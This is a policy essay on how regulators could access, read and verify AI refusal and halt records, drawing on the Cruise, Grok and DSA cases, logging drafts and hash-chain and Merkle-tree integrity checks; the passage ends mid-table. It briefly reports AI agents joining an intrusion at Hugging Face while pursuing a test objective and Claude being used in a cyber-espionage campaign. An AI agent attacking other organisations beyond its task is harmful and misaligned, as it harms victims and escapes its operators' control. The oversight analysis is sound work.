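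The best-documented case of an owner leaving something out involves a self-driving car. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop. The department said it learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

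Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise had meant to show regulators the full video but that a bad internet connection had probably kept them from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than a hundred employees knew about it by then. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

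Cruise left out what the car did after it halted, though the car's own recording had contained this from the first night. A regulator able to open that recording wouldn't have depended on Cruise's internet connection or on what its staff chose to mention. The case is only a partial guide to refusals, because regulators knew about the crash and could ask about it, while people outside a company normally don't know when a filter has blocked something.

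X's risk reports are a milder example. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, though X had already built it into the network. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged that it had the risk under control. X may have read the law as not covering Grok, but Vergnolle rejects that reading because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. Either way, X decided what to include in its reports to the Commission.

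The same law created the nearest thing to a public collection of refusal records. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to send the EU's transparency database an entry, with the reason, each time they remove or restrict something a user posted. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million entries from the eight largest social media platforms in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. Much of the data was inconsistent, and X's was the most inconsistent.

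In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) studied entries from the same early period. Automated systems found and decided most cases across the platforms as a whole, but X reported using no automation. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X.

These discrepancies don't prove that anyone meant to mislead. Trujillo and colleagues also found that the database's structure didn't fully suit what the platforms had to report, which probably explains some of the discrepancies. The studies do show that a company's individual entries and its published totals can disagree without outsiders being able to tell which is right. The researchers noticed the disagreement because each company had given two accounts of the same decisions, whereas for AI refusals there is usually one account at most.

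Delay is harder to interpret than omission. OpenAI took some time to tell Australia about an incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A delay like this may mean that a company is hiding something or that it is still working out what happened. A regulator that could read the company's logs, including when staff or monitoring systems first flagged the activity, would have a much better chance of telling which.

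One objection is that AI companies have disclosed embarrassing incidents voluntarily. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its own agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group Anthropic believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and that Anthropic had banned the accounts. This was in effect a public account of a halt. If companies volunteer this much, a regulator might do better to encourage them than to treat them as suspects, particularly if compulsory access made their staff more careful about what they write down.

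This is good evidence that companies don't simply hide whatever they can, but weaker evidence that their accounts are complete. According to Perez, OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face intrusion described a single system that went astray while pursuing its test objective. The reports that OpenAI, METR and Redwood published in August instead described some 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI may well have told the truth as it understood it in July, but a regulator acting on that account would have prepared for the wrong kind of failure. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's account left out the technical details outsiders needed to check it.

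Outsiders see only the incidents that companies choose to disclose, which also makes voluntary disclosure a poor guide to the rest. Both of these disclosed incidents were dramatic. A company may feel obliged to announce that its agents have broken into another firm, but it is unlikely to announce that refusals fell by a third after it loosened a filter.

So the premise seems to hold in a modest form. A regulator usually can't tell whether a company's account is complete, whatever the company's intentions, and that is enough to make it want a source of its own. The premise doesn't require that most companies deceive their regulators, a claim the evidence wouldn't support.

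### What regulators can learn without direct access

Defenders of existing powers can point to the Grok inquiry. Ofcom can demand information from X, and the law requires X to answer accurately, completely and on time. If a company fails in its duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Using these powers, Ofcom discovered that users who had not proved they were adults could, in certain conditions, still see pornography that X was supposed to keep from them. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it.

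In that case, a regulator found a broken safeguard and got it repaired without direct access. A regulator also doesn't have to treat improvement as sufficient. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in the same month, Ofcom told X it still had serious concerns about illegal hate and terrorist material, even though X had become faster at dealing with it.

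Compulsory requests are probably enough for many purposes, especially when a regulator already knows what went wrong and roughly when. They work less well for refusals, because the regulator may not know what to ask. Ofcom could ask X about Grok's pictures because they had been widely seen. If Grok had instead been wrongly refusing to help rape victims write to the police, there would have been no pictures to alert Ofcom, and it might not have known to ask.

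How well a fine deters a company also depends on the chance that the regulator will notice a bad answer. Suppose a company expects a fine of £18 million if Ofcom catches it leaving out an awkward set of records, and puts the chance of being caught at one in twenty. Its expected loss is £900,000, which may be less than it would lose by handing over the records. A larger fine or a higher chance of detection would raise the expected loss, but a regulator that can read only what the company sends has few ways to improve detection. In the Cruise case, California's regulator learned about the dragging from another agency.

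Regulators sometimes have only the company's word to rely on. Perez describes how the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete a face-recognition model it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. An outsider can't readily confirm that a model is gone, because anyone can copy one, so the order relied on the company's statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. Requests about refusals have the same weakness when only the company has a copy of the log.

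Regulators' requests for information also come late. After the agent incidents of 2026, the ICO asked a number of developers, and the organisations that test with them, how they had assessed the risks beforehand and which protections they had been using. When the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The companies will presumably word their replies carefully. But these requests are not the only reason the Grok inquiries have been slow. Ofcom has to let X respond to its provisional findings before it decides anything, and would have to do so even if it had read every record on the first day.

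Outside testing does not rely on what the owner reports. After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters prompted Grok to see what it would produce. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters told it that the subjects did not consent. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* added that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer of them than before.

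This is a valuable result, and it took only a few weeks. It shows that the safeguards were unreliable in early February. But testers see only a refusal or an image, so they can't tell how unreliable the safeguards had been in December, how often other users got refusals, or whether the failures came from a weak filter or from a route with no filter.

Researchers can count what a system publishes, as the CCDH did. On 15 January it checked the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and found 29 still public on X. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit images on Grok's platform. But Grok was unusual in posting so much of its output publicly. Most people use image generators and chatbots in private, so outsiders have nothing to sample. Engadget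 noted reports that the standalone Grok app was still undressing people in images after X had restricted the feature on the network, but the CCDH's count covers only what appeared on X.

Even public material may be inaccessible if the owner objects. AlgorithmWatch complains in *Sexualized images on X* that X has actively blocked it from finding and flagging such images. A regulator can order a company to give researchers access, but the remedy then depends on the company's cooperation.

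Hired auditors can get much more access. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, had access to the company's internal messages and staff. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had set out to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to the Department of Justice that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. The firm's conclusion does not strictly contradict that admission, since it covered only the evidence reviewed so far, but a federal prosecutor would probably have worded it less gently.

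An auditor with full access to the log could tell a company's board almost everything about its refusals, but the regulator and the public would learn only what the auditor's contract allowed. The audit would also cover a particular period, and a filter can change the week after the report is finished. An auditor with a legal mandate and continuous access to the records would avoid these limits, but that would be direct access rather than an alternative to it.

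Whistleblowers are good at revealing what logs leave out. A refusal record might show that a filter let more requests through after a certain date, and an employee could explain that a manager had ordered the change because customers were leaving. Vergnolle cites internal documents that supposedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. Refusal records don't include staffing levels, which explain much of what the records show.

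But a whistleblower has to notice something, think it wrong and accept a risk to her career. Deliberate wrongdoing is more likely to lead someone to report than a badly tuned classifier that refuses one lawful request in fifty. She will probably bring a few documents chosen because they are alarming, and a regulator can't estimate a refusal rate from those. The regulator would have to go back to the owner for a complete set of records.

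Tests, demands, auditors and leaks all work best when something has gone visibly wrong. They can expose a broken promise, and in the Grok case they exposed several things that X had not volunteered. They are weakest on ordinary, continuing questions, such as how often a safeguard acts, whether that rate has changed since last month, and which lawful requests it blocks. Even in combination, they seem unlikely to answer these questions reliably. If regulators don't need the answers, though, the case for direct access is much weaker than its supporters suppose.

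### Whether the gain is worth the cost

Judging the fourth premise requires weighing the risks of direct access against its benefits. Refusal records contain other people's requests, some of them intimate or dangerous, and an overseer who can read them could misuse or lose them. Whether direct access is worthwhile depends on how large these risks are and how far safeguards can reduce them.

The gain from direct access will vary a great deal between systems. It is probably small for an assistant that answers questions about opening hours, because anyone can test it and few people suffer if it refuses wrongly. It is larger for a system that millions of people use in private, that refuses many requests, and whose mistakes leave no public trace. The case is also strong for an agent that can move money or change medical records, even if it has few users, because an investigator may need to know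 which halts worked, which failed, and in what order. A rule requiring the same access to all of these systems would be hard to justify, and a regulator could reasonably start with those whose refusals are hardest for outsiders to observe.

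## What a refusal record must contain and how an authority would read it

Suppose the regulator can now open all 30,000 of the image service's refusal records for the day, but each contains only a time, a request number and the word "refused". The regulator still can't tell whether the service blocks satirical pictures of politicians. The records need fields that provide evidence for the findings an authority may want to make.

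### Working backwards from a finding

A company might claim that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that nobody can check this claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify a rule, period or record. The auditor and the company should first agree which version of which rule applies, which emails count, which records will be used as evidence, who writes them and how the auditor will decide. The records may then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. One unapproved email is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email. If the claim is undecidable, the auditor names the missing record so the company knows what to log next time.

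A question can be undecidable even when the log is unaltered and has no gaps. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) gives a test called evidentiary adequacy. Many findings of fact depend on whether an event belongs to a legally defined category and how it relates to other events. A record can settle such a finding only if it contains both the category and the relation.

For example, one agent in a bank may read confidential papers about a merger while another sends messages to the trading desk. The bank permits both actions and has a problem only if information from the papers reaches the traders. A list of who did what, and when, doesn't show whether the messages drew on the papers. Protecting the list from tampering would not help, because it never recorded where the content of the messages came from.

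Refusal records can fail Janssen's test in the same way. If Grok's filter had labelled its refusals "adult content", Ofcom could not have told from the label whether a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person who had not consented, which is the distinction that matters in British law.

Janssen argues for the test but has not yet tried it on people. He plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts. The first would get bare logs, the second would get logs that show relations between events, and the third would get logs that show both relations and legal categories. He accepts that his test is false or trivial if the panel with bare logs does as well as the panel with the fullest records. He also notes that a record can pass the test and still be false or incomplete.

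The table applies this approach to four findings that an authority might want to make about refusals.

| Finding | What the records must show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard fired | The component and its version, its decision, the time, and anything that got through | Whether it would fire on a similar request |
| The refusal was justified | The request in context, the rule in force that day, and the ground for refusal | Whether the rule is a good one |
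| The system consulted a human | Who decided, with what authority, what they saw, and whether they could still stop the action | What they understood |
| Similar users got similar treatment | Answered and refused requests, with some way to group users and requests | Why any difference arose |

Whether a safeguard fired is usually the easiest thing for an authority to establish. The record also needs to show which version of the safeguard was running, because a company may replace its classifier on Tuesday and then receive complaints about what happened on Monday. Shi and DiFranzo say an auditor needs to see the versions of the policy, the model and the surrounding program, among other things. For a halt, the record must also list what the agent had already done. If an employee stops the order for 500 chairs after it has reached the supplier, the supplier will still deliver the chairs even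 though the safeguard fired.

To judge whether a refusal was justified, a reviewer has to read the request and compare it with the rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the matched rule, the risk score and the approval status among the fields to log for each policy decision. The matched rule is probably the most useful of these. A risk score of 0.94 indicates the classifier's confidence, but the classifier can still be wrong. The authority must also decide whether to check the refusal against the company's own rule or against the law, since a refusal can follow a company rule that is itself unlawful.

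Companies can easily overstate human involvement. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's chat interface logs that the user confirmed the message, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of approval. The interface entry shows only that someone confirmed the message under that user's account. Zhao cites a draft standard on agent identity, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Janssen adds that a person can intervene only if she has the authority and enough time before the action takes effect. For example, a record that a manager received an alert at 10:02:14 is little evidence that she could have stopped a payment that left at 10:02:15.

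Janssen's test covers facts about particular events, so it excludes equal treatment, which is a pattern across many decisions. Suppose the image service refused 300 pictures mocking the governing party and 100 mocking the opposition. The difference wouldn't show bias if users had asked for 6,000 pictures of the governing party and 2,000 of the opposition, because the service would have refused 5% of each. The regulator can't calculate these rates from refusals alone. It may find it easier to send the service pairs of requests that differ only in the politician's name, although this tests only the current version.

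### An Internet-Draft on refusal events

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a set of fields for recording refusals by systems that generate text, pictures or other content. It is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has not endorsed. SCITT is an architecture for transparency services, which enter signed statements in an append-only log and return a receipt for each. Kamimura cites the Grok episode as a reason for the proposal.

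Under the draft, a service writes an ATTEMPT entry when a request arrives, before any safety check. It then writes exactly one outcome for that attempt (DENY, GENERATE or ERROR). Every entry contains its type, its own number, the time and the name of the AI system. The table shows the other fields.

| Entry | What it records | Other required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A request arrived | Fingerprint of the prompt, type of input | Fingerprints of attached files, session number, pseudonym for the user, model, policy |
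| DENY | The system refused it | Number of the ATTEMPT | Risk category, risk score, reason, whether a human reviewer took part |
| GENERATE | The system produced content | Number of the ATTEMPT | Fingerprint of the output |
| ERROR | The system failed | Number of the ATTEMPT | Error code, error message |

On an ordinary day, the image service would write 1,000,000 ATTEMPT entries, 30,000 DENY, 968,000 GENERATE and 2,000 ERROR. The three outcomes add up to the number of attempts, as the draft requires. An ATTEMPT with no outcome would show up as a gap, but this check would not prove that the service logged every attempt.

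Almost everything in the draft that explains a refusal is optional, which is a weakness for an overseer. A company could comply fully with a pair of entries showing that a text prompt arrived at 10:02:14 and that the system refused it a second later. The regulator wouldn't learn which rule applied, which component acted or whether a person took part. The optional field for human review holds only yes or no, whereas *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, has a field for the identity of the person who approved an action. A regulator that adopted Kamimura's format would need to make several optional fields compulsory and add a few of its own, which the format allows.

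The draft has barely been tried in practice. Kamimura's organisation has published a trial implementation but has not assessed it against the draft, and he knows of no other implementation. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records in a proceeding.

More general standards are further along. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* sets out requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems and reached a final-draft stage in August 2026. A European logging standard was awaiting approval in late September. Zhao was unable to read either text, but found that the other current drafts describe what a system should record without specifying which records would settle a particular claim.

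### What a hash leaves out

Kamimura's format stores a hash of each prompt, a fixed-length fingerprint calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, but one extra comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can turn the hash back into the text. The draft forbids storing the original prompt, partly so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful material.

A fingerprint is useful for investigating an individual complaint. If a cartoonist kept the exact wording of her request, the regulator can calculate its fingerprint, find the matching ATTEMPT and see whether the outcome was DENY. The company can't then claim that it logged the request as answered. But the match fails if she misremembers one word, or if the service added instructions to her prompt before calculating the fingerprint.

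Fingerprints are nearly useless for the regulator's broader question about satire. A reviewer can't read the prompt from its fingerprint, so she can't judge whether the refusal was justified. She also can't group similar requests, because "the prime minister as a clown" and "a clown who looks like the prime minister" have unrelated fingerprints. She could count exact repeats, and she could search by risk category if the company filled that field in, but she would then be relying on the label she wants to check.

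The privacy protection is also limited, because anyone with access to the log can calculate the fingerprints of thousands of likely prompts and look for matches. This would work well for short, common requests and badly for long, unusual ones. Kamimura acknowledges the risk and suggests limiting who can search the log, how fast they can search it and how long entries are kept.

One solution is to keep the prompts in a separate store and their fingerprints in the log. The authority could then open a prompt, calculate its fingerprint and confirm that nobody had swapped the text. This amounts to direct access only if the authority can open the store on its own, with suitable safeguards for the people whose prompts are in it. The draft's ban seems to concern the log entries, though its wording is broad enough to cover more.

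### Events that are hard to classify

A company could lower its refusal rate by changing what it counts as a refusal. To prevent this, each component should log its own decision, and another entry should show what the user finally received. The regulator can then apply its own definition.

A partial answer is a refusal event because the service declined part of the request, and the record should show which part got through. For example, a user might ask for a four-panel cartoon and receive three panels because a filter blocked the fourth. If the filter stopped the fourth panel while the service was drawing it, the event is also a halt. Kamimura's format allows only one outcome per request, so the company would have to record the cartoon as either GENERATE or DENY, and both would be misleading without an extra field.

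A refusal is harder to spot when the request goes to another model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that if their work resembles risky computer-security activity, their requests may go to GPT-5.2 as a fallback. The user still gets an answer, so a log of final outcomes would show an ordinary success. But a safeguard stopped the chosen model from answering, so this is a refusal event followed by another model's answer. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a log for coding agents with separate fields for the model requested and the model used. Comparing the two would reveal the switch even if the user never saw a notice. Both fields are optional in that format, so a rule on refusal records would have to require them.

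A user's settings can also change the outcome. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation. Two people could send the same message and trigger the same classifier, but one would get an answer from a different model and the other a pause. A regulator who compared only the outcomes might think the classifier had treated them differently. The names of outcomes also vary between logs. UK AISI's testing software labels a final refusal "content_filter", while Anthropic's responses use "refusal", so a search for either term would miss entries in the other log.

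Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that a crashed agent can look exactly like one that has paused for a good reason. *OpenPort Protocol* therefore distinguishes success, denial and failure, and gives each denial a fixed reason code. However, the arithmetic in Kamimura's draft would not reveal a wrong label. If the image service recorded 500 of its 2,000 faults as refusals, the outcomes would still add up to 1,000,000.

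Sometimes an event is both a fault and a refusal. An engineer may set up a filter so that if it crashes, the service blocks everything until the filter restarts. A control then refuses requests that no rule forbids. These are refusal events, and the recorded ground should be that the safety check was unavailable. Otherwise an hour's outage would look like a surge in harmful requests.

When an agent pauses and then resumes, the final outcome again doesn't show the refusal event. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose recording the time of the pause, the blocked tool, the missing condition, the user's message, what the agent did about the problem and the result. To resolve the problem, the agent may ask the user a question, make one limited check or hand the decision to a person. In their payroll example, the agent asks which Sarah should get the bonus. This blocks a payment that hasn't started,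 so the pause is a refusal event but not a halt. The eventual payment should have its own entry, linked to the pause. If nobody answers the question, the record should show that the task lapsed.

If an authority counted an agent's questions as refusals, a careful agent would look obstructive. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by using separate codes for denial and review. An agent gets a denial if it declares one tool and tries to use another, and a review if it reports unresolved uncertainty.

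If possible, the program that enforces a pause should supply the reason for it. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested agents without enforced pauses, an AI judge estimated that Llama 3.1 8B named the missing condition in about 49% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 96%. With enforced pauses, the program named the condition in every block because it was built to do so.

Finally, one component may refuse a request and another may overrule it. Suppose the image service's filter blocks a cartoon and an employee releases it ten minutes later. The record should contain both decisions, the employee's identity, and her authority to release the cartoon. Kamimura's format would record the outcome as GENERATE, but its standard field for human involvement exists only in DENY. The employee's decision would not be recorded unless the company added a field for it.

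These choices affect the reported refusal rate. Suppose the image service refused 30,000 requests outright, and its filter blocked another 4,000 that a second model then answered. The refusal rate would be 3% if it counted only requests that were never answered, and 3.4% if it counted every request the filter blocked. Both figures are correct, so a company should have to publish its definition with the number.

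### Sampling the answered requests

Even well-labeled refusal records can't show which harmful requests a company's AI answered. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly criticize research on AI models for having good tests for models that refuse too much but few for models that refuse too little.

One experiment shows how misleading a refusal log could be. GPT-4o had written instructions to pause before risky actions, but no program enforced them. It blocked 100 of 120 hazardous actions but completed only one of 24 tasks the user had properly authorised. A log of its refusals would contain the 100 correct refusals and many mistaken ones, but none of the 20 hazardous actions it failed to block.

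The regulator therefore needs a sample of answered requests too, but a small random sample may miss rare harms. Suppose 968 of the image service's 968,000 answers on one day were harmful, or one in a thousand. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain one harmful answer on average, but about 37% of samples that size would contain none. A sample with none would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 2,900 harmful answers a day.

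A targeted sample would find more of them. The regulator could look at requests that the filter scored just below its refusal limit, or at users who got several refusals and then succeeded after changing a few words. Kamimura's draft has a field for the risk score in DENY but not in GENERATE, so a company using only the standard fields couldn't show which answers had scored just below the limit. The regulator still needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate, because a targeted one picks suspicious cases.

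Deliberate tests can fill some of the remaining gap. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, describes a signed record of attacks that an operator runs against its own agent system. Each entry contains the system's exact refusal message, or the label "unexpected_pass" if the guard failed. These records can reveal failures before they hurt anyone. But the operator runs the tests and signs the results, and the format doesn't prove which version of the system the operator tested. A regulator would be wise to run some of the attacks itself.

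### Reading a thousand refusals

The regulator can't read all 30,000 of the image service's refusals, but it can learn a good deal about the service from a random sample of 1,000, as long as it draws the sample itself.

A reviewer reads each request, the rule and the recorded ground, and marks the record as mislabelled if the ground doesn't fit the request. She finds that 50 of the 1,000 records, or 5%, are mislabelled. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance, is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.69 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. The estimate for the whole day is therefore roughly 1,500 mislabelled refusals, and plausibly between 1,100 and 1,900.

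A refusal can be mislabelled and still be correct. For example, the service may have recorded "violence" when it rightly refused to make a sexual image of a real person. Suppose 30 of the 50 mislabelled refusals were correct and the service should have answered the other 20 requests. The estimated rate of refusals that were both mislabelled and wrongful is then 2%, or about 600 a day, with an interval of 1.1% to 2.9%. The regulator would probably care much more about this figure than about the 5% rate of mislabelling.

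The interval allows for chance but not for the reviewer's mistakes. If she wrongly flags 2% of the correct records and misses none of the bad ones, about 19 of her 50 findings are false alarms. To measure how often two reviewers disagree, a second reviewer could spend another ten hours reading the 50 flagged records and 150 unflagged ones without seeing the first reviewer's answers.

A general sample is also a poor way to study a small group of refusals. If 450 of the day's refusals concern political satire, the sample will contain only about 15 of them. Five wrongful refusals among those 15 would give a rate of 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The regulator would do better to read all 450, which would take 22.5 hours. It would have to search the prompts as well as the company's labels to find them, because the service may have filed the satire under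 "violence" or "real person".

### Staff, expertise and a duty to act

At three minutes each, the 1,000 refusals take 50 hours, or about a week and a third for one full-time reviewer. Reading all 30,000 refusals from a single day would take 1,500 hours, or 40 working weeks. Sampling is therefore the only realistic method unless software does most of the reading, and even then the regulator would need people to check the software.

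The regulator can save a lot of time by sampling less often. Reviewing a new sample of 1,000 refusals every day would take nine or ten full-time reviewers. One sample of 1,000 from the week's 210,000 refusals would estimate the weekly rate almost as precisely as a daily sample estimates the daily rate, because precision depends mainly on sample size. Adding 1,000 answered requests a week would bring the work to about 100 hours, or fewer than three reviewers. But a regulator responsible for twenty such services would need more than fifty reviewers.

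Reviewing an agent's halt will take longer than the three minutes that may be enough for a cartoon, because the reviewer may have to follow hundreds of steps through several companies' logs. At three hours per halt, a reviewer could cover fewer than 17 in the same 50 hours. An authority that oversees agents should probably read few cases and choose them carefully, starting with halts that failed or came too late.

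The work also requires different kinds of knowledge. A reviewer can't recognise satire in a language she doesn't read, and she may need a pharmacist to assess a refused question about drug doses. The work also needs someone who understands the classifier, someone to design the samples, and a lawyer to translate the company's categories into legal ones. A small regulator might share specialists with other authorities or hire an independent audit firm, but it would need enough expertise of its own to judge the firm's work.

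If the regulator finds from the records that the service wrongly refuses about 600 requests a day and does nothing, users are no better off. They may even be worse off, because the company can tell its critics that the regulator has full access and has raised no objection. A law that grants direct access should therefore also require the authority to respond to serious findings within a set time, and to give reasons if it decides not to act.

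Such a duty should cover only what the regulator's staff have reviewed and any warnings they have received. If the regulator were responsible for every entry it could read, it would have to answer for a million requests a day from this service alone, and it might sensibly refuse the access. Not every finding should lead to a fine. Wrong labels may call for a correction, while an agent that makes payments without the required approval may need to stop at once. If a question can't be decided from the records, the authority can order the company to log the missing field.

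The authority also has to check whether its action worked. Suppose the company says it has fixed the labels, and a second sample of 1,000 contains 25 mislabelled records instead of 50. The rate has fallen by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.8 to 4.2, so the improvement is probably real. If the second sample contains 40, the improvement could easily be due to chance, and the authority would need a larger sample before closing the case.

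## How to check that the records are complete and unaltered

Suppose the regulator is due to open the image service's log on a Monday, and over the weekend the company deletes 400 of its 450 records of refused political satire. The regulator still has direct access and can open every remaining record exactly as stored, without anyone selecting or delaying what it sees. It finds 50 refused cartoons and decides that the complaints were exaggerated.

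Access is of little use if the company can change the log first. The regulator needs to know whether anyone has altered the entries and whether any are missing. Cryptography works well against alteration but helps much less with requests the company never logged, because there is no entry to protect.

### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest protection is a digital signature. The service signs the hash of an entry with a private key, a number that only the service holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the service signed exactly that text. If a hacker changes "DENY" to "GENERATE", the check fails.

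The regulator has to get the public key from a source it trusts, not from the record itself. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, tells verifiers not to rely on a key that arrives inside the record. Otherwise anyone could invent a record, sign it with their own key and enclose the matching public key. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed the gap. He considers a signature checked against an enclosed key worse than no signature, because it gives false assurance.

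A signature does not protect the records from the company itself, which holds the private key. The company can rewrite an entry and sign the new version, which will pass the signature check.

A *hash chain* makes changes to a log harder to hide, because each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If the company changes entry 5,000, the hash stored in entry 5,001 no longer matches. To hide the change, the company has to recalculate every later entry, but a computer can do that for a day's log in seconds. The chain therefore constrains the company only if somebody else holds a recent hash. If the regulator receives the latest 64-character hash every midnight, it can detect any later change to that day's entries.

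Zhao reports an experiment from another preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28. The sample is small and the report is second-hand, but one would expect the hash chain to miss them because it checks entries only against one another, not against what the agent did.

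Checking one refusal against a hash chain means working through every entry between it and the latest hash. A *Merkle tree* is quicker. The log's operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the *root*, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. In a log of eight entries, a reader who has the root and the entry needs only three other hashes, called an *inclusion proof*, to confirm that the entry is in the log. The image service writes 2,000,000 entries a day, an attempt and an outcome for each request, and an inclusion proof for a log of that size needs at most 21 hashes.

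The operator can also supply a *consistency proof*, which shows that Tuesday's log contains all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order, with new ones only at the end. A log that grows only in this way is *append-only*. A regulator that keeps each day's root can ask for these proofs to check whether anyone has removed or changed an entry since the regulator received that root.

### Receipts and outside witnesses

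In all of these arrangements, the company can still run the log itself while the regulator holds a few hashes. With a transparency service, somebody else can run the log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes how this works. The IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The architecture is mainly for records about software, but it can carry other kinds of statement.

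To register a refusal, the image service would sign the entry and send it to the transparency service. The transparency service would check the signature, apply its published admission rules, add the entry to its append-only log and return a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof, which anyone can check later without contacting the transparency service. If the company deletes the refusal from its systems, the transparency service still has the entry, or at least its hash.

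Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation. A notary can confirm who signed a letter without knowing whether the letter is true. Similarly, a receipt proves that the company made a statement, but not that the statement is true. They also point out that a company can register some statements and withhold others.

The approach grew out of Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A browser can reject a certificate that comes without a receipt, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) cites this system as evidence that append-only logs can address completeness. But the comparison works only if somebody rejects unlogged items, and nobody does that for refusals. The image service's user gets the same notice whether or not the company logged the refusal.

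A law could give users part of the browser's role by requiring the image service to send every user a receipt with its answer. A cartoonist who got a refusal without a receipt would then know that something was wrong. Most users would never check for one, but the company couldn't tell which ones would.

The company can also change an entry before registering it, so a shorter delay gives it less opportunity to do so. Kamimura suggests in his refusal-events draft that a company should register daily if its participation is voluntary, within minutes if the law requires records, and within seconds if it wants the highest assurance. The image service receives about 700 requests a minute, so with a five-minute delay the company could still rewrite the entries for about 3,500 requests at any moment. Daily registration would raise that number to up to a million.

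The transparency service could also cheat by keeping two versions of its log, one with the 400 satire refusals and one without, and showing the regulator the shorter version. Birkholz and colleagues call this *equivocation*. Each version would pass every internal check.

If a log service shows different contents to different parties, outside witnesses can expose it by comparing roots. When the regulator and a consumer group hold different signed roots for a log of the same size, the service's own signatures prove that it showed them different contents. Kamimura lists three ways to arrange the comparison. Verifiers can exchange roots, the company can register each entry with several services, or somebody can publish the roots in a public ledger. Publishing the root elsewhere also exposes an operator that rebuilds its whole log, because the new root won't match the published one. Witnesses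 need only the roots, so they learn nothing about anybody's prompts.

None of these checks helps if the company and the transparency service agree to leave an entry out before anyone publishes a root. Kamimura's draft states that it offers no protection against such collusion.

### The completeness rule

The draft's main check for missing entries is a piece of arithmetic:

attempts = refusals + generations + errors

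The regulator has to check that each attempt has exactly one outcome, as well as comparing the totals, because the totals would still balance if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. The transparency service doesn't check this.

On an ordinary day, the image service's log gives 1,000,000 = 30,000 + 968,000 + 2,000. A small gap between attempts and outcomes can be harmless. If a picture takes ten seconds to produce, about 116 requests will be in progress at midnight, so the log will show their attempts but not yet their outcomes. The outcomes should appear soon afterwards. Kamimura recommends that companies document how long this normally takes. Without that documentation, a company could describe any missing outcome as late.

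The table shows how the rule copes with four ways of falsifying the day's log.

| What the company does | What the log then shows | Gap | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
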